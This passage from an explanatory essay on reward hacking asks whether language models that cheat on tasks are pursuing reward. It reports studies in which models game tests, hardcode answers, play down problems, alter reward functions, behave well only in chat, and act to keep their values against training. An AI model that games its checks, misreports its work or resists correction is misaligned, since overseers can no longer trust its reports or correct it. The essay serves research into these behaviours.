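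The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked as an agent. This looks like one of Kokotajlo's if-else compromises, and it would have misled anyone who tested the model only by chatting to it. In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, much as it did for the computer security class.

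Anthropic's researchers chose environments open to cheating and told the model how to cheat, so we can't tell from their results how often this would happen in an ordinary training run. Yudelson and Ivanov got a milder result in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on varied coding environments that allowed cheating. Both models learned to cheat, kept cheating in environments with a different structure, and sought reward more often than before. gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But neither model developed the severe misbehaviour seen in Anthropic's study. The studies used different models and training methods, so it isn't clear which difference explains the milder result.

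Narrow training can also have broad benefits. OpenAI researchers rewarded models for truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science and education. The models improved on most of the more than 50 separate tests of good behaviour used.

A model's behaviour could also depend on what its work is for. Suppose a model completed fewer items on a set of coding tasks when it believed the results would go to one project rather than another, although the same grader scored both. Pure reward-seeking would explain this poorly, because a model that pursued only its score would have no reason to treat the projects differently. But the comparison alone wouldn't show whether the model was acting on a settled value or reacting to something narrower in how the tasks were described.

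Some real models act to keep their values when they believe training would change those values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this in an essay on experiments by Anthropic, Redwood Research and others.

### Does reward hacking show that a model wants reward?

Language models cheat on their tasks often enough that people have asked Turner whether reward is the optimisation target after all. Turner replies that the term "reward hacking" has covered two different things since Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016. One is trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function. The other is specification gaming, or finding a solution the designers did not intend, such as a program that returns stored test answers instead of computing them. Turner thinks almost all the reward hacking developers have seen is specification gaming.

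A model can game its specification without wanting reward. If programs that game the specification have earned reward before, training will have strengthened the model's habit of writing them, just as it strengthened the bin robot's habit of picking up wrappers. Turner's 2022 essay is about what agents come to value, so a model that takes unintended shortcuts doesn't contradict it.

Turner also does not accept a model's written reasoning as proof that it values reward for its own sake. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may instead be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AI systems talk in its training text, or pursuing reward as a means to something else. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic led a model step by step from mild cheating towards altering its own reward function. The model altered the function in far fewer than 1 per cent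 of about 33,000 trials.

Turner has said that it would count as being wrong if ordinary reinforcement learning, with no instruction to maximise reward, produced a system that chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70 per cent of the time, in many different contexts. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. Turner now considers this more likely than in 2022, partly because models are now trained on human writing that describes clever AIs as always trying to get reward, and may come to fit that description.

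Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues, by contrast, that the misbehaviour of current models, though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly resembles the result of motives centred on performing well in training and evaluations. A desire for reward is one such motive. Current models write test answers into their programs, train on test data, and play down problems in their work. All of these behaviours make the model appear to have done well, though a separate habit could explain each one.

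*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, including one that involves tampering with the reward. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This shows that training can teach a model to exploit a flaw it can find, which Turner doesn't deny. Because the exploits earned the reward, the results don't show what the models pursue. The bin robot would also learn to open the lid if its makers left it ajar and the robot happened to knock the counter a few times.

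Højmark and colleagues' method provides better evidence, because it measures whether a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. They applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the cheating version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. Learning to cheat and paying attention to the grader therefore seem to go together, but to very different degrees in the two models. Højmark and colleagues say that neither implies the other. A model could cheat by skipping difficult tests purely out of habit, and a model that cared about its grader could behave well as long as the grader rewarded good behaviour.

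Evidence from inside models also suggests that habit is not the whole explanation. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes between environments that are easier and harder to exploit. When researchers steered the model's internal activity against its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. So that representation helped produce the behaviour, at least in those environments.

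Little of this meets Turner's conditions. The late version of o3 broke its promise to finish the task, so it did not have to choose between the task and the reward. The model that answered 4 when asked for an odd number did give up the task to please a grader, but the researchers picked that transcript as a striking example. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts. That is well short of 70 per cent, and such actions need not interfere with the reward signal.

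Turner and Redwood Research can therefore both be largely right about current models. Some models plan for reward in some settings, but nobody has yet shown that ordinary training produces a reward optimiser in Turner's sense.

A version of the switched-off counter would be a useful next experiment. Researchers could use invented documents to make a model believe that nothing will score a certain kind of task, then check whether it still cheats on that task. A model that pursued only a grader's approval would have no reason to cheat. A model that cheated from habit would probably still cheat, but so would one that did whatever a grader would have rewarded, like the robot that bins the shopping. To tell those two apart, the researchers would also have to change the model's beliefs about what the absent grader used to reward.
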